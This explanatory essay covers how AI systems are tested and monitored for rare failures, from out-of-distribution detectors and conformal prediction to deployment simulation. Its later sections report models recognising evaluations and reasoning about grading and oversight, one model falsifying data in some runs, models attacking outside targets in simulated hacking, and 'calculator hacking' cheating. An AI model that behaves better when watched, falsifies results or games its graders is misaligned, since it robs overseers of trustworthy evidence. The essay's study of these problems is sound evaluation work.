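The simplest detector flags an input when the model's highest softmax probability is low. This probability is max_k exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(z_j), where z_k is the model's raw score for class k. The detector needs no extra computing, but it can miss unfamiliar inputs because ReLU networks can be overconfident on them, as Hein and colleagues proved.

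The energy score uses the same raw scores but adds them up differently:

E(x) = −T · log Σⱼ exp(z_j / T)

T is a constant, usually 1. Familiar inputs tend to have lower energy, as *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) explains. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the same formula but reverses the direction, a mistake that would make a detector flag the wrong inputs. Suppose a model with two classes gives one photograph scores of 12 and 2 and another scores of 5 and −5. The gap is 10 in both cases, so the top probability is the same, 99.995 per cent. The energies are about −12 and −5, which makes the second photograph look less familiar. This works because networks tend to produce larger scores when they find features they have learned, but this isn't guaranteed. In the regions far from the training data that Hein's team studied, the top score can grow without limit, and then an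 input looks more familiar by its energy score the further away it is.

Which score works better depends on the network. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) compared both, along with the largest raw score, on three image networks. It measured the share of unfamiliar inputs wrongly accepted when the threshold accepts 95 per cent of familiar ones. Energy did best on one network, the largest raw score on another, and the highest class probability on the third. A carmaker that replaces its network may therefore have to choose its detector again.

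Both scores also leave out much of what the network has computed. A network condenses an input into a list of numbers h, its internal representation, then multiplies h by a fixed matrix to get the class scores. If h has 500 numbers and there are 50 classes, changing h along any of at least 450 independent directions has no effect on the class scores. An input can be very unusual in those directions and still receive a confident answer. *CORE* (2026) calls this a "fundamental blind spot" of methods that use only the class scores.

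Distance methods look at h itself. The best known, the Mahalanobis distance, treats the training examples of each class as a cloud with centre μ_k and a shared spread Σ. Its square is

d²(x) = min_k (h − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_k)

Dividing by the spread makes a small deviation count heavily in a direction where the training examples hardly vary. Another version makes no assumption about the shape of the clouds. It measures the distance from the new input's representation to the closest training representations, as *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes.

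Distance-based methods depend on the network representing the differences that matter between inputs. In *CORE*'s benchmarks, the performance of these methods varied most between the two main designs of image network. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports that detectors with strong results on varied photographs get worse when all the training data comes from one domain, such as medical images or factory inspection. A plausible reason is that training only on chest X-rays does not require a network to represent what distinguishes an X-ray from a holiday photograph, so it may represent the photograph as similar to the X-rays. Hospitals would therefore be unwise to rely on a detector's results on everyday pictures.

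The fourth approach is to train M copies of the model from different random starting points and measure how much they disagree. Let p_m be the probabilities from copy m, p̄ their average, and H(p) = −Σ_k p_k · log p_k a measure of how evenly a set of probabilities is spread. Then

disagreement = H(p̄) − (1/M) · Σ_m H(p_m)

If four copies each give two signs a probability of 50 per cent, the disagreement is zero, because they agree that the picture is ambiguous. If two copies are certain of one sign and two are certain of the other, the disagreement is log 2, or about 0.69, the maximum for two classes. The wide spread among D'Amour's 50 image classifiers on pixelated pictures suggests why disagreement can help detect unfamiliar inputs. But running M models takes M times as much computation, and copies trained on the same data can learn the same shortcut. Several networks trained on Geirhos's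 stars and moons would probably all have learned to rely on position and given the same wrong answer.

### Near and far cases

The 2023 edition of OpenOOD, a public benchmark, compared many detectors. The table shows results for a standard network trained on ImageNet. The measure is again the AUC, here for how well a detector ranks unfamiliar pictures as more suspicious than familiar ones. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

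| Detector | Unfamiliar pictures similar to the training classes | Clearly different pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 76% | 85% |
| Energy | 76% | 89% |
| Nearest neighbours | 71% | 90% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 55% | 74% |

The first column covers what researchers call near cases, and the second covers far cases. The energy and nearest-neighbour detectors do better than the simplest method on far cases, but none of the three other methods beats it on near cases. The quay sign is a near case for a sign reader because it has the same shape and colours as other European warning signs, and only the picture in the middle is new.

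A detector that is better at spotting unfamiliar inputs can be worse at spotting mistakes. *VOLTA* (2026) cites a finding that many methods detect unfamiliar inputs better than the highest class probability does, but are worse at separating right from wrong answers on familiar inputs. A self-driving car needs both abilities to protect its passengers. Many of Waymo's school-bus violations might not have triggered a detector of unfamiliar images, because a stopped bus in daylight is an ordinary image.

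### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 0.1 per cent of inputs are unfamiliar. A detector catches 95 per cent of them and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the rest, which would be an excellent result on most benchmarks. Out of a million inputs:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Familiar | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |
| Total | 50,900 | 949,100 | 1,000,000 |

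Only 950 of the 50,900 alarms are correct, or about 2 per cent. In general, if π is the share of unfamiliar inputs, c the share of them that the detector catches and f the false-alarm rate,

share of alarms that are correct = π · c / (π · c + (1 − π) · f)

For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate f would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.1 per cent while the system still caught just as many unfamiliar inputs. This problem doesn't show up in the AUC, which is calculated from pairs of one unfamiliar and one familiar input and so doesn't depend on how rare unfamiliar inputs are.

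The detector in the example is still informative. An alarm raises the probability that the input is unfamiliar from 0.1 to 1.9 per cent, and silence lowers it to about one in 19,000. Whether this is useful depends on how disruptive the response is. With about fifty false alarms for each real one, a car can reasonably ease off the accelerator at every alarm, but it can't stop on a motorway each time.

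### What Fang and colleagues proved

Fang, Li and colleagues proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that for some ranges of circumstances, no training procedure can produce a successful detector, however many examples it receives.

In their set-up, an input is unfamiliar if its correct answer is not among the classes the model knows. The training data contains only familiar inputs. The system's overall error in use is

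R = (1 − π) · R_in + π · R_out

where R_in is the error on familiar inputs, including false alarms, and R_out is the error on unfamiliar ones, which is the share the detector misses. Call each combination of familiar inputs, unfamiliar inputs and π a world. Detection is learnable for a collection of worlds if a single training procedure gets ever closer to the lowest error that the type of model allows, in every world in the collection, as the number of training examples grows.

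Their first impossibility theorem shows that, over the collection of all worlds, detection is not learnable for any model type that can both accept and reject inputs. The difficulty comes from overlap, where the same input could be either familiar or unfamiliar. Suppose a tenth of the familiar photographs are so blurred that they look exactly like a tenth of the unfamiliar ones. If 1 per cent of inputs are unfamiliar, the detector should accept the blurred photographs, and its error will be 0.1 per cent. If 99 per cent are unfamiliar, accepting them gives an error of 9.9 per cent, while rejecting them gives 0.1 per cent. The training data is the same in both worlds, so the detector cannot learn from it which policy is right, however much data it has.

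Unfamiliar inputs are very unlikely to make up 99 per cent of what a car encounters, and developers may have a rough idea of their actual share, π. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) assume that the learner knows π, and note that detection can then be learnable in some cases even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap.

Under the second impossibility theorem, detection is not learnable for the usual kinds of neural network when the number of possible inputs is infinite, even if no input could be both familiar and unfamiliar. Any finite training set leaves gaps between its examples, and the inputs in those gaps could be either familiar or unfamiliar. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to digital photographs, because each pixel has a limited number of values. But a colour picture of only 32 by 32 pixels has 256^3,072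 possible versions, so the exemption makes little practical difference.

Fang's team also proved that detection is learnable, under suitable conditions on the model and the space of inputs, when every unfamiliar input is at least some fixed distance τ from all the familiar ones. The nearest-neighbour detector then succeeds given enough data. This fits the better benchmark results on far cases. Near cases may overlap with familiar inputs, so detection may be impossible for some of them, and the team did not establish which ones can be learned. They concluded that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

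Later work has narrowed the result without overturning it. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) showed that similar limits apply to the AUC, so the limits don't come from having to choose a threshold. Garov and Chaudhuri used a weaker definition of learning, in which the number of examples needed may depend on the world. They found that a lack of overlap is still not enough, but detection becomes learnable if there is also a minimum distance or if the probabilities vary smoothly from one input to the next. They suggest that practical detectors may work because real data and benchmarks happen to have such properties.

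The theorems show that no detector can be guaranteed to work on every kind of unfamiliar input, but a detector can still work well in a particular setting. A supplier therefore has to say which kinds of unfamiliar input its detector covers, and it can't list the unknown scenarios in Area 3 of ISO 21448.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the model's single answer with a set of answers. It guarantees, under one condition, that the set contains the right answer at a rate of at least 1 − δ, where δ is the error rate the developers will tolerate.

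1. The developers hold back n labelled examples that the model has not trained on.
2. For each one they calculate s = 1 − (the probability the model gave to the correct answer), so a high s means the model did badly.
3. They sort these values and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, as the cutoff q.
4. For a new input, the set includes every answer whose probability is at least 1 − q.

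The set then contains the correct answer with a probability of at least 1 − δ. With 999 held-back examples and δ = 10 per cent, q is the 900th smallest value. If the new input comes from the same source as the others, its s is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It falls in the first 900 places with a probability of 90 per cent, and in those cases the set includes the correct answer. This holds even if the model is inaccurate, although a poor model produces large sets.

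The condition is exchangeability, which means that the held-back examples and the new input would be just as probable in any other order. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy it. A distribution shift generally breaks it, because the new input is no longer equally likely to take each place. If the developers collected their examples by day, s will tend to be higher at night and will exceed the cutoff more than 10 per cent of the time.

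Even without a shift, the guarantee applies only to average coverage. In the earlier example, where one photograph in a thousand shows a road at night, the sets could miss the right answer on every night photograph and still achieve 90 per cent coverage overall, provided they included it for 90.1 per cent of the daytime photographs. If a fifth of the driving were at night, overall coverage would drop to about 72 per cent.

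Statisticians can restore the guarantee after a covariate shift by giving more weight to the held-back examples that resemble the new conditions. This requires knowing how much the frequency of each kind of input has changed, and it fails for kinds that are absent from the held-back data. If the quay sign isn't among the model's classes at all, no prediction set can contain the right answer.

Developers can use the same ranking argument to set a detector's threshold. If they set it so that 5 per cent of held-back familiar inputs trigger an alarm, they can guarantee a false-alarm rate of about 5 per cent as long as exchangeability holds. They can't guarantee a catch rate in the same way, because they would need a representative sample of unfamiliar inputs.

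### How often language models guess

A language model can decline to answer in plain words, but it first has to detect that it lacks the relevant knowledge. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of this ability, made for Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models. The original version had 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The current version, v1.1, drops questions that had become too easy.

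The company calls its main measure of guessing the hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

When GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort failed to give the correct answer, it gave a wrong one 59 per cent of the time, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on 17 November. This doesn't mean that 59 per cent of all its answers were wrong, because the formula leaves out correct answers. The rate for the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol was 55 per cent. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) had reported 50 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

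The company also publishes the share of correct answers and a net score, which is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong. From these we can work out roughly what happens in a hundred questions:

| Model and effort setting | Correct | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
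| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum) | 79 | 12 | 9 | about 57% |

The company's leaderboard puts Fable 5.2 first for both correct answers and net score. The 57 per cent is calculated from rounded scores and could be off by several points. Fable's rate is much higher than Argon's partly because of the formula. Fable answers more questions correctly, so the ones it fails on are fewer and probably harder. It still gives about six times as many wrong answers as Argon, and 31 more correct ones.

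A low rate can be a sign of caution rather than knowledge. A model that refused every question would score zero, and the third-lowest rate on the current leaderboard, 8 per cent, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. The same model can also guess more when it has more room to reason. Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 4 per cent at medium effort and 11 per cent at high effort.

How often a model should guess depends on how bad a mistake would be. The net score gives one point for a correct answer, takes one away for a wrong answer and gives nothing for a refusal. If a model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p) points on average, so it should answer whenever p is above 50 per cent, and a fair number of those answers will be wrong. If a hospital considers a wrong dose nine times as bad as a correct one is good, the model should answer only when p is above 90 per cent.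 This calculation requires a reliable estimate of p, and a model's confidence is least reliable on unfamiliar inputs.

The test consists of short questions with known answers, so it provides little evidence about whether a model summarising a discharge letter would detect that the letter was unlike anything in its training data.

### What happens after an alarm?

Hodge and colleagues say developers should decide before release how to respond to a monitor's alerts, including what to do immediately and how to judge the problem's effect. The main options are to stop, abstain or ask a person.

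Stopping works for machines that are safe when still. A warehouse robot can usually stop safely, but a car that stops in a motorway lane or in front of an ambulance creates a new danger. Pulling over first can be worse, as when the Cruise taxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian. The car also has to find a safe place to stop using the same cameras and software that have just triggered the warning. A separate, simpler system that only checks for obstacles would help if it doesn't fail under the same conditions.

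Garov and Chaudhuri describe abstention as the simplest way to deal with unfamiliar inputs. It suits tasks that can wait, such as reading a scan, but a person then has to do them. Suppose a hospital uses a model to summarise 20,000 discharge letters a year, with the detector from the base-rate example. The detector would flag about 1,020 letters, of which 19 would be unfamiliar, and miss one unfamiliar letter. If a doctor spends ten minutes on each flagged letter, finding those 19 takes about 170 hours. Patients with rare diseases or letters in a minority language would get the automatic summary least often, and their doctors might have the least time to spare.

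A system that asks a person for help relies on that person being available, having time to understand the situation and knowing the answer. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 70 metres in the five seconds a driver might take to look up and make sense of the road. Remote staff can have more time if the car has stopped, but an event such as the San Francisco power cut can make many cars ask for help at once, and a team large enough for an average day is then too small. The person can also be wrong, like the remote assistant in Austin who told a Waymo that the school bus had no active signals. Frequent false alarms make such mistakes more likely, because someone who has dismissed fifty in a row has little reason to look closely at the next one.

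## How much do passed tests prove about rare failures?

Detectors and human helpers will miss some unfamiliar inputs, so developers still rely mainly on tests to decide whether a system is ready for release. A long run of passed tests puts an upper limit on how often the system fails. That limit is higher than most people expect, especially for edge cases, and it holds only if the tests resemble real use.

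### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on each use with probability p, and testers run n independent tests drawn from the same source as real use. The probability that all n come out clean is (1 − p)^n. To see which failure rates a clean run makes implausible, we look for the p at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and call 3/n a 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than one test campaign in twenty would come out clean. (The bound doesn't mean that the rate is probably near 3/n. It may well be zero.)

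Ten thousand tests without a failure therefore put an upper bound of 0.03 per cent on the failure rate. At that rate, a person who uses the system a few times a week would rarely see a failure. But a service used a million times a day could fail 300 times a day and still have had a one-in-twenty chance of passing every test.

The bound is far weaker for edge cases. If they make up 0.1 per cent of random tests, about ten of the ten thousand tests are edge cases. The approximation 3/n is too rough for so few tests, but solving the equation exactly gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26 per cent. The system could be getting a quarter of edge cases wrong, and the other 9,990 tests provide no information about that.

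Testers can improve on this by choosing edge cases deliberately. If a system passes 3,000 edge-case tests without a failure, the bound falls to 0.1 per cent. But this holds only if the tests are a fair sample of the edge cases that will come up in use, and testers can sample only from the kinds they know about or can generate.

A single failure in n tests raises the 95% upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n. If the developers then fix the fault, they have a different system, and strictly speaking the count of passed tests starts again from zero.

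### Hundreds of millions of miles

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research institute RAND, asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. Americans were dying at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. With a confidence level C and a failure rate F per mile, the same equation gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F) = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

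A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to put a ceiling on their death rate. Estimating the rate to within 20 per cent would take much longer. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have to cause (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. A safer fleet would need even longer because it would cause deaths less often.

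Injury rates take fewer miles to test than death rates because injuries are more common. Human drivers have about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a system matches them. Waymo's crash record can therefore support claims about injuries long before it can support claims about deaths.

Real fleets have since covered distances that looked out of reach in 2016. Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023) reports that the company passed its first million miles with nobody at the wheel in January 2023. A million miles without a death is compatible with a death rate 275 times the human one. By September 2025 Waymo had driven 127 million miles and was adding about two million a week. Even with no increase in that pace, it would have reached about 250 million by early December 2026, so it is probably close to the RAND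 figure or past it.

The 275 million miles are enough only if no one dies, even in a crash another driver causes, because the human rate counts every death on the road. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. The calculation also depends on the car staying the same, but at two million miles a week, driving 275 million miles takes more than two and a half years, and Waymo changes its software much more often than that.

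Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot demonstrate safety before release. Waymo's mileage is consistent with their conclusion, since the company drove most of those miles while carrying passengers.

### The older argument from aviation

Flight-control software engineers faced a harder version of this problem decades ago. The usual target for an airliner is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flying hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years with a thousand copies of the system running at once. Butler and Finelli argued in 1993 that testing therefore cannot establish such reliability for software.

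They also rejected the popular workaround of having separate teams write versions of a program and multiplying the versions' failure probabilities. Two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours would, if independent, fail together once in ten billion hours. But the versions may fail on the same difficult inputs, and showing that they don't would take as much testing as the original claim. The same objection applies to a car with two neural networks trained on similar data.

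Littlewood and Strigini, also writing in 1993, considered a system that has run for t hours without failing. If testers started with no idea of the failure rate, the probability that the system will run for another s hours without failing is about t/(t + s). After a thousand hours without a failure, the chance of another thousand is only about one-half.

Engineers usually have some idea of how reliable a component is before they test it, and this affects how much passed tests prove. Suppose they have analysed a simple design and are 90 per cent sure that it has no fault, and think that a faulty component would fail once in 10,000 uses. A faulty component would have about a 5 per cent chance of passing 30,000 tests, so passing them all lowers the chance that the component is faulty from 10 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. Without the earlier analysis, the rule of three would leave a failure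 rate of one in 10,000 just about plausible after the same tests.

The conclusion depends on the 90 per cent figure, which is hard to justify for a neural network. D'Amour's 50 image classifiers scored alike on ordinary tests but differed on pixelated pictures. This suggests that the record of an earlier version, the most obvious source for such a figure, may not carry over to the cases of most interest.

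Importance sampling reduces the number of tests by making dangerous conditions more common and then correcting for it. Each failure under conditions x counts with the weight

(probability of x in use) / (probability of x in the tests)

Suppose heavy rain occurs on one trip in a thousand, and engineers simulate 1,000 trips, half of them in heavy rain. The car crashes on ten of the wet trips and none of the dry ones. Each crash is weighted by the real share of wet trips divided by the simulated share, 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated crash rate is 10 · 0.002/1,000, or one in 50,000 trips. With ordinary random trips, 1,000 simulations would probably have shown no crash. For the estimate to be accurate, engineers must know how common each condition is in use and include every condition in which the car fails.

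Engineers can also count events more frequent than crashes, such as near-misses. If a fleet has a thousand near-misses for every crash, counting near-misses yields useful statistics a thousand times sooner. This depends on the ratio staying the same, which is a reasonable guess for faults of timing or judgement, where a slightly worse near-miss would be a crash, but a poor one for faults of perception. A car that cannot detect a certain kind of trailer won't brake for it at all, so it may crash without any near-misses beforehand.

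### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

All of these methods count failures. A different question is how much of the world the tests have missed, and there is a surprisingly simple way to estimate it. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If a record contains N observations, and N₁ kinds of thing occur in it exactly once, then

probability that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ N₁ / N

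The reason is that if we remove one observation from the record, its kind will be missing from the rest only if that kind occurred exactly once. Removing each of the N observations in turn therefore leaves a kind missing N₁ times, so the next observation should be of a kind not seen before about N₁/N of the time.

Say a test fleet drives 100,000 kilometres and logs 50 objects lying or standing in the road:

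| Object | Times seen |
|---|---|
| Piece of tyre | 21 |
| Deer | 12 |
| Cardboard box | 8 |
| Ladder | 4 |
| Mattress | 2 |
| Sofa | 1 |
| Horse | 1 |
| Canoe | 1 |

Three kinds of object occur only once, so about 3/50, or 6 per cent, of the objects the fleet meets next will be of kinds not on the list. That is three such objects per 100,000 kilometres, so a commercial fleet covering a million kilometres a day should expect around 30 a day.

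The estimate is rough when N₁ is so small, and it depends on how finely the engineers sort the objects. If they divided pieces of tyre by size and shape, many of the 21 would become one-offs and the estimate would rise sharply. It makes sense to put objects in separate categories when the car has to respond to them differently. The method also can't predict what the new objects will be or whether they will be dangerous.

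Koopman argues that the common practice of driving until something goes wrong and then fixing it achieves little if the tail of rare situations is heavy, meaning that much of the total risk comes from kinds of situation that are each extremely rare. Good and Turing's formula is useful for judging this argument.

A car that meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles will meet about ten in a test programme of ten million miles. If there are only ten kinds of surprise, all equally common, the programme will encounter about six of them, and fixing those removes 63 per cent of the risk. If there are 100,000 equally common kinds, the same amount of testing will almost certainly turn up a different kind each time, and fixing all ten removes only 0.01 per cent of the risk.

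A team can tell whether its failures come from a few kinds or many by counting the failures whose kind has occurred only once. With ten kinds, these make up about 37 per cent of failures, which matches the 37 per cent of risk that remains. With 100,000 kinds, they make up almost all failures. A team whose failures keep turning out to be new should therefore not be much reassured by having fixed the old ones.

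Koopman's argument is strongest when each repair covers only the case that prompted it. Some repairs are much broader, such as making a car stay still after it hits a person, which would have prevented the dragging in the Cruise accident. A model that generalises well may also get better at many related situations after training on one. But somebody has to test for this wider effect, ideally on situations that weren't used to design the repair.

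### Forecasting rare answers

Testers can precisely measure one kind of near-miss in language models. A model chooses its words partly at random, so a request it has just refused may get a harmful answer on the next attempt, or on the ten-thousandth. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a query's elicitation probability as the share of its answers that show some unwanted behaviour. A thousand refused queries look identical in an ordinary test, but some may be much more likely than others to produce a failure.

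The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, found that the riskiest queries follow a regular pattern. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. For large n, approximately,

−log Q(n) = C · n^(−k)

The forecast comes from fitting the constants C and k to the ten riskiest queries in a test and extending the curve. Suppose one query in 100 produces the behaviour at least once in 10⁶ attempts, and one in 1,000 at least once in 10⁴. The exponent falls from 6 to 4, so it shrinks to two-thirds of its value each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Multiplying 4 by two-thirds twice, to reach 100,000 queries, gives about 1.78. One query in 100,000 would therefore be expected to produce the behaviour in about 1.7 per cent of attempts, though no query in the test came close to that rate.

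To check the method, the researchers had a Claude model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when going from 900 queries to 90,000. Across all settings, however, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the misses must have been large. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also made the more dangerous mistake, underestimating the risk, in 72 per cent of cases, compared with 34 per cent for the new method.

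Risk can also build up across many queries that are each unlikely to produce a harmful answer. The probability of at least one harmful answer is 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability that query i produces one. If each of a million queries has a one in 100,000 chance, at least one harmful answer is practically certain. The team forecast this probability for up to 500,000 queries from tests of 100 or 1,000 queries. Forecasts from 1,000 queries had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

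In most of these experiments, a "harmful answer" meant one specific sentence, because its probability takes little compute to calculate. A smaller trial on Claude 3.5 Haiku counted any answer containing a key word as harmful, and the forecasts were still fairly accurate. They were similarly accurate for multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down, though a model's choice between two options may not reliably predict what it does when free to act.

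The method extrapolates up to about three orders of magnitude beyond the test, which is an improvement on the rule of three. It assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and that the ten riskiest test queries already lie on the curve that the worst queries in use will follow. Jones and colleagues did not study shifts in the distribution or attackers who adapt to the model's answers. If the worst query in use is of a kind missing from the test, like the canoe in the road, the curve contains no information about it.

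### When tests and use come apart

Every calculation so far needs tests that resemble use. OpenAI has tried to secure this by replaying real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

1. They draw random conversations that users have had with the current model, and remove identifying details.
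2. They cut each one off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply.
3. Another model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about having used a tool.
4. The rate of each kind becomes the forecast for the new model, and after release the researchers measure the real rate in the same way.

The analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When a rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the replay predicted the direction 84 per cent of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI also tests with deliberately difficult prompts, the replay was right 92 per cent of the time and the difficult prompts 54 per cent, barely better than chance.

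For GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked about as well overall as the replay. The replay did better mainly where rates had changed substantially, and there it was closer in 8 of 11 cases. That advantage has some value, because those are the changes a developer most needs to know about.

The largest forecasting error was for a form of cheating that the team calls calculator hacking. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. This seems to have happened mainly because the simulated tools did not behave like the real ones. The users' messages were less of a problem, since with a perfect copy of the tools the largest remaining error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

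Before the GPT-5.4 comparison, the team also set a limit on how rare a behaviour it could hope to detect. It predicted only that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in about 0.003 per cent or more of traffic, which is the rule-of-three bound for 100,000 clean conversations. In a service with a billion conversations a day, a behaviour just below that rate could occur almost 30,000 times daily.

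Replayed conversations are also always old. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more over time under a single model than they did when a new model arrived, although changes in OpenAI's instructions to its models may explain some of this. People will also give a more capable model tasks they would not have given its predecessor, and no sample of past conversations includes those tasks.

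The resemblance can also break down when test items leak into the training data, because a model that has seen the answers may pass without being able to handle similar cases. When GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, OpenAI worried about this and built a new version from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra still did far better than its predecessor, so leaked answers can't explain all of its skill. But fresh tests are usually small. For a system that has to avoid failures, 20 passes with no failures would still allow a failure rate of up to 14 per cent.

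Developers can also spoil a test by reusing it. If they repeat the same thousand cases after every change and adjust the system until it passes, those cases are no longer independent draws, and the rule of three no longer applies. The cases remain useful for checking that an old fault has not returned.

When a developer updates a system after testing, it can be unclear which version the results describe. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers independent tests, run in autumn 2026, of several variants of the same underlying model with different safeguards. With the separate biological filters turned off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help in evading the screening of dangerous biological orders. After the testers reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. All variants with the full production safeguards refused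 throughout, so users were apparently never exposed. But because the same test gave opposite results within about two weeks, a report that named only the model, and not the variant, would have been misleading.

### Models that recognise a test

Some systems behave differently because they are being tested. In 2015, American regulators found that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and pollute less during it. Language models can do something similar without being programmed to, because their training data includes a great deal about how people test AI, and many tests look contrived.

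*‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised that it was being tested and told researchers it would prefer them to be honest about it. OpenAI studies a broader behaviour it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about grading or oversight outside the situation described to it. OpenAI notes that metagaming is harmless in itself but is a precondition for evading monitoring.

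Suppose a model passes 10,000 tests but recognises half of them as tests. If it behaves better when it knows it is being tested, only the other 5,000 count, and the upper bound on its failure rate in use doubles to 0.06 per cent. If it recognises all of them, passing any number of tests puts no limit on that rate.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being in an evaluation in 41.1 per cent of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the maximum, compared with 27.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5 at the high setting. In one task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo said that, because Astra showed so much awareness of being evaluated and there was so little time for testing, low rates of misbehaviour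 were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects future versions to be aware of every evaluation unless OpenAI changes course. That is a guess about a trend, but the published rates may well be too low, since they include only awareness that a model writes down in its reasoning, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

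Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In simulated hacking exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the whole environment might be fake, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only because it believed that nothing was real, the 60 runs overstate the danger. The institute could not yet tell whether this was the reason, and noted that other models had attacked real systems after wrongly calling them simulated.

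OpenAI recommends treating tests in which a model reasons about how it is being graded much like tests whose answers have leaked. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, it added a warning that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

Replaying real work makes tests much more realistic. In simulations built from OpenAI's internal coding traffic, Astra reasoned about grading and oversight almost exactly as often as it did in actual use. But ordinary traffic contains few of the rare situations in which a failure would be worst. Testers who want many of them have to construct them, and the more extreme the situation, the more easily a model can detect that it is artificial.

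### What a proof can cover

In formal verification, a program proves that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated set, rather than testing a sample of inputs.

Suppose a single ReLU unit calculates y = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂), where x₁ is between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ is between 0.1 and 0.3, and the system behaves safely whenever y is above 0.2. The smallest possible value of 2x₁ − x₂ is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and the largest is 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1, so y is always between 0.5 and 1.1, which is above the safety threshold. This proof covers infinitely many inputs and, unlike a test result stated at 95 per cent confidence, doesn't depend on which inputs were sampled. For a whole network, a verifier calculates such ranges layer by layer. The ranges tend to become too wide to be useful, and more exact methods can take impractically long on large networks.

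In 2017, Katz and colleagues used this approach to verify small networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. They proved, among other things, that most of the networks would never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance, angle and speed. A few numbers described each encounter, so the researchers could specify exactly which encounters the proof covered.

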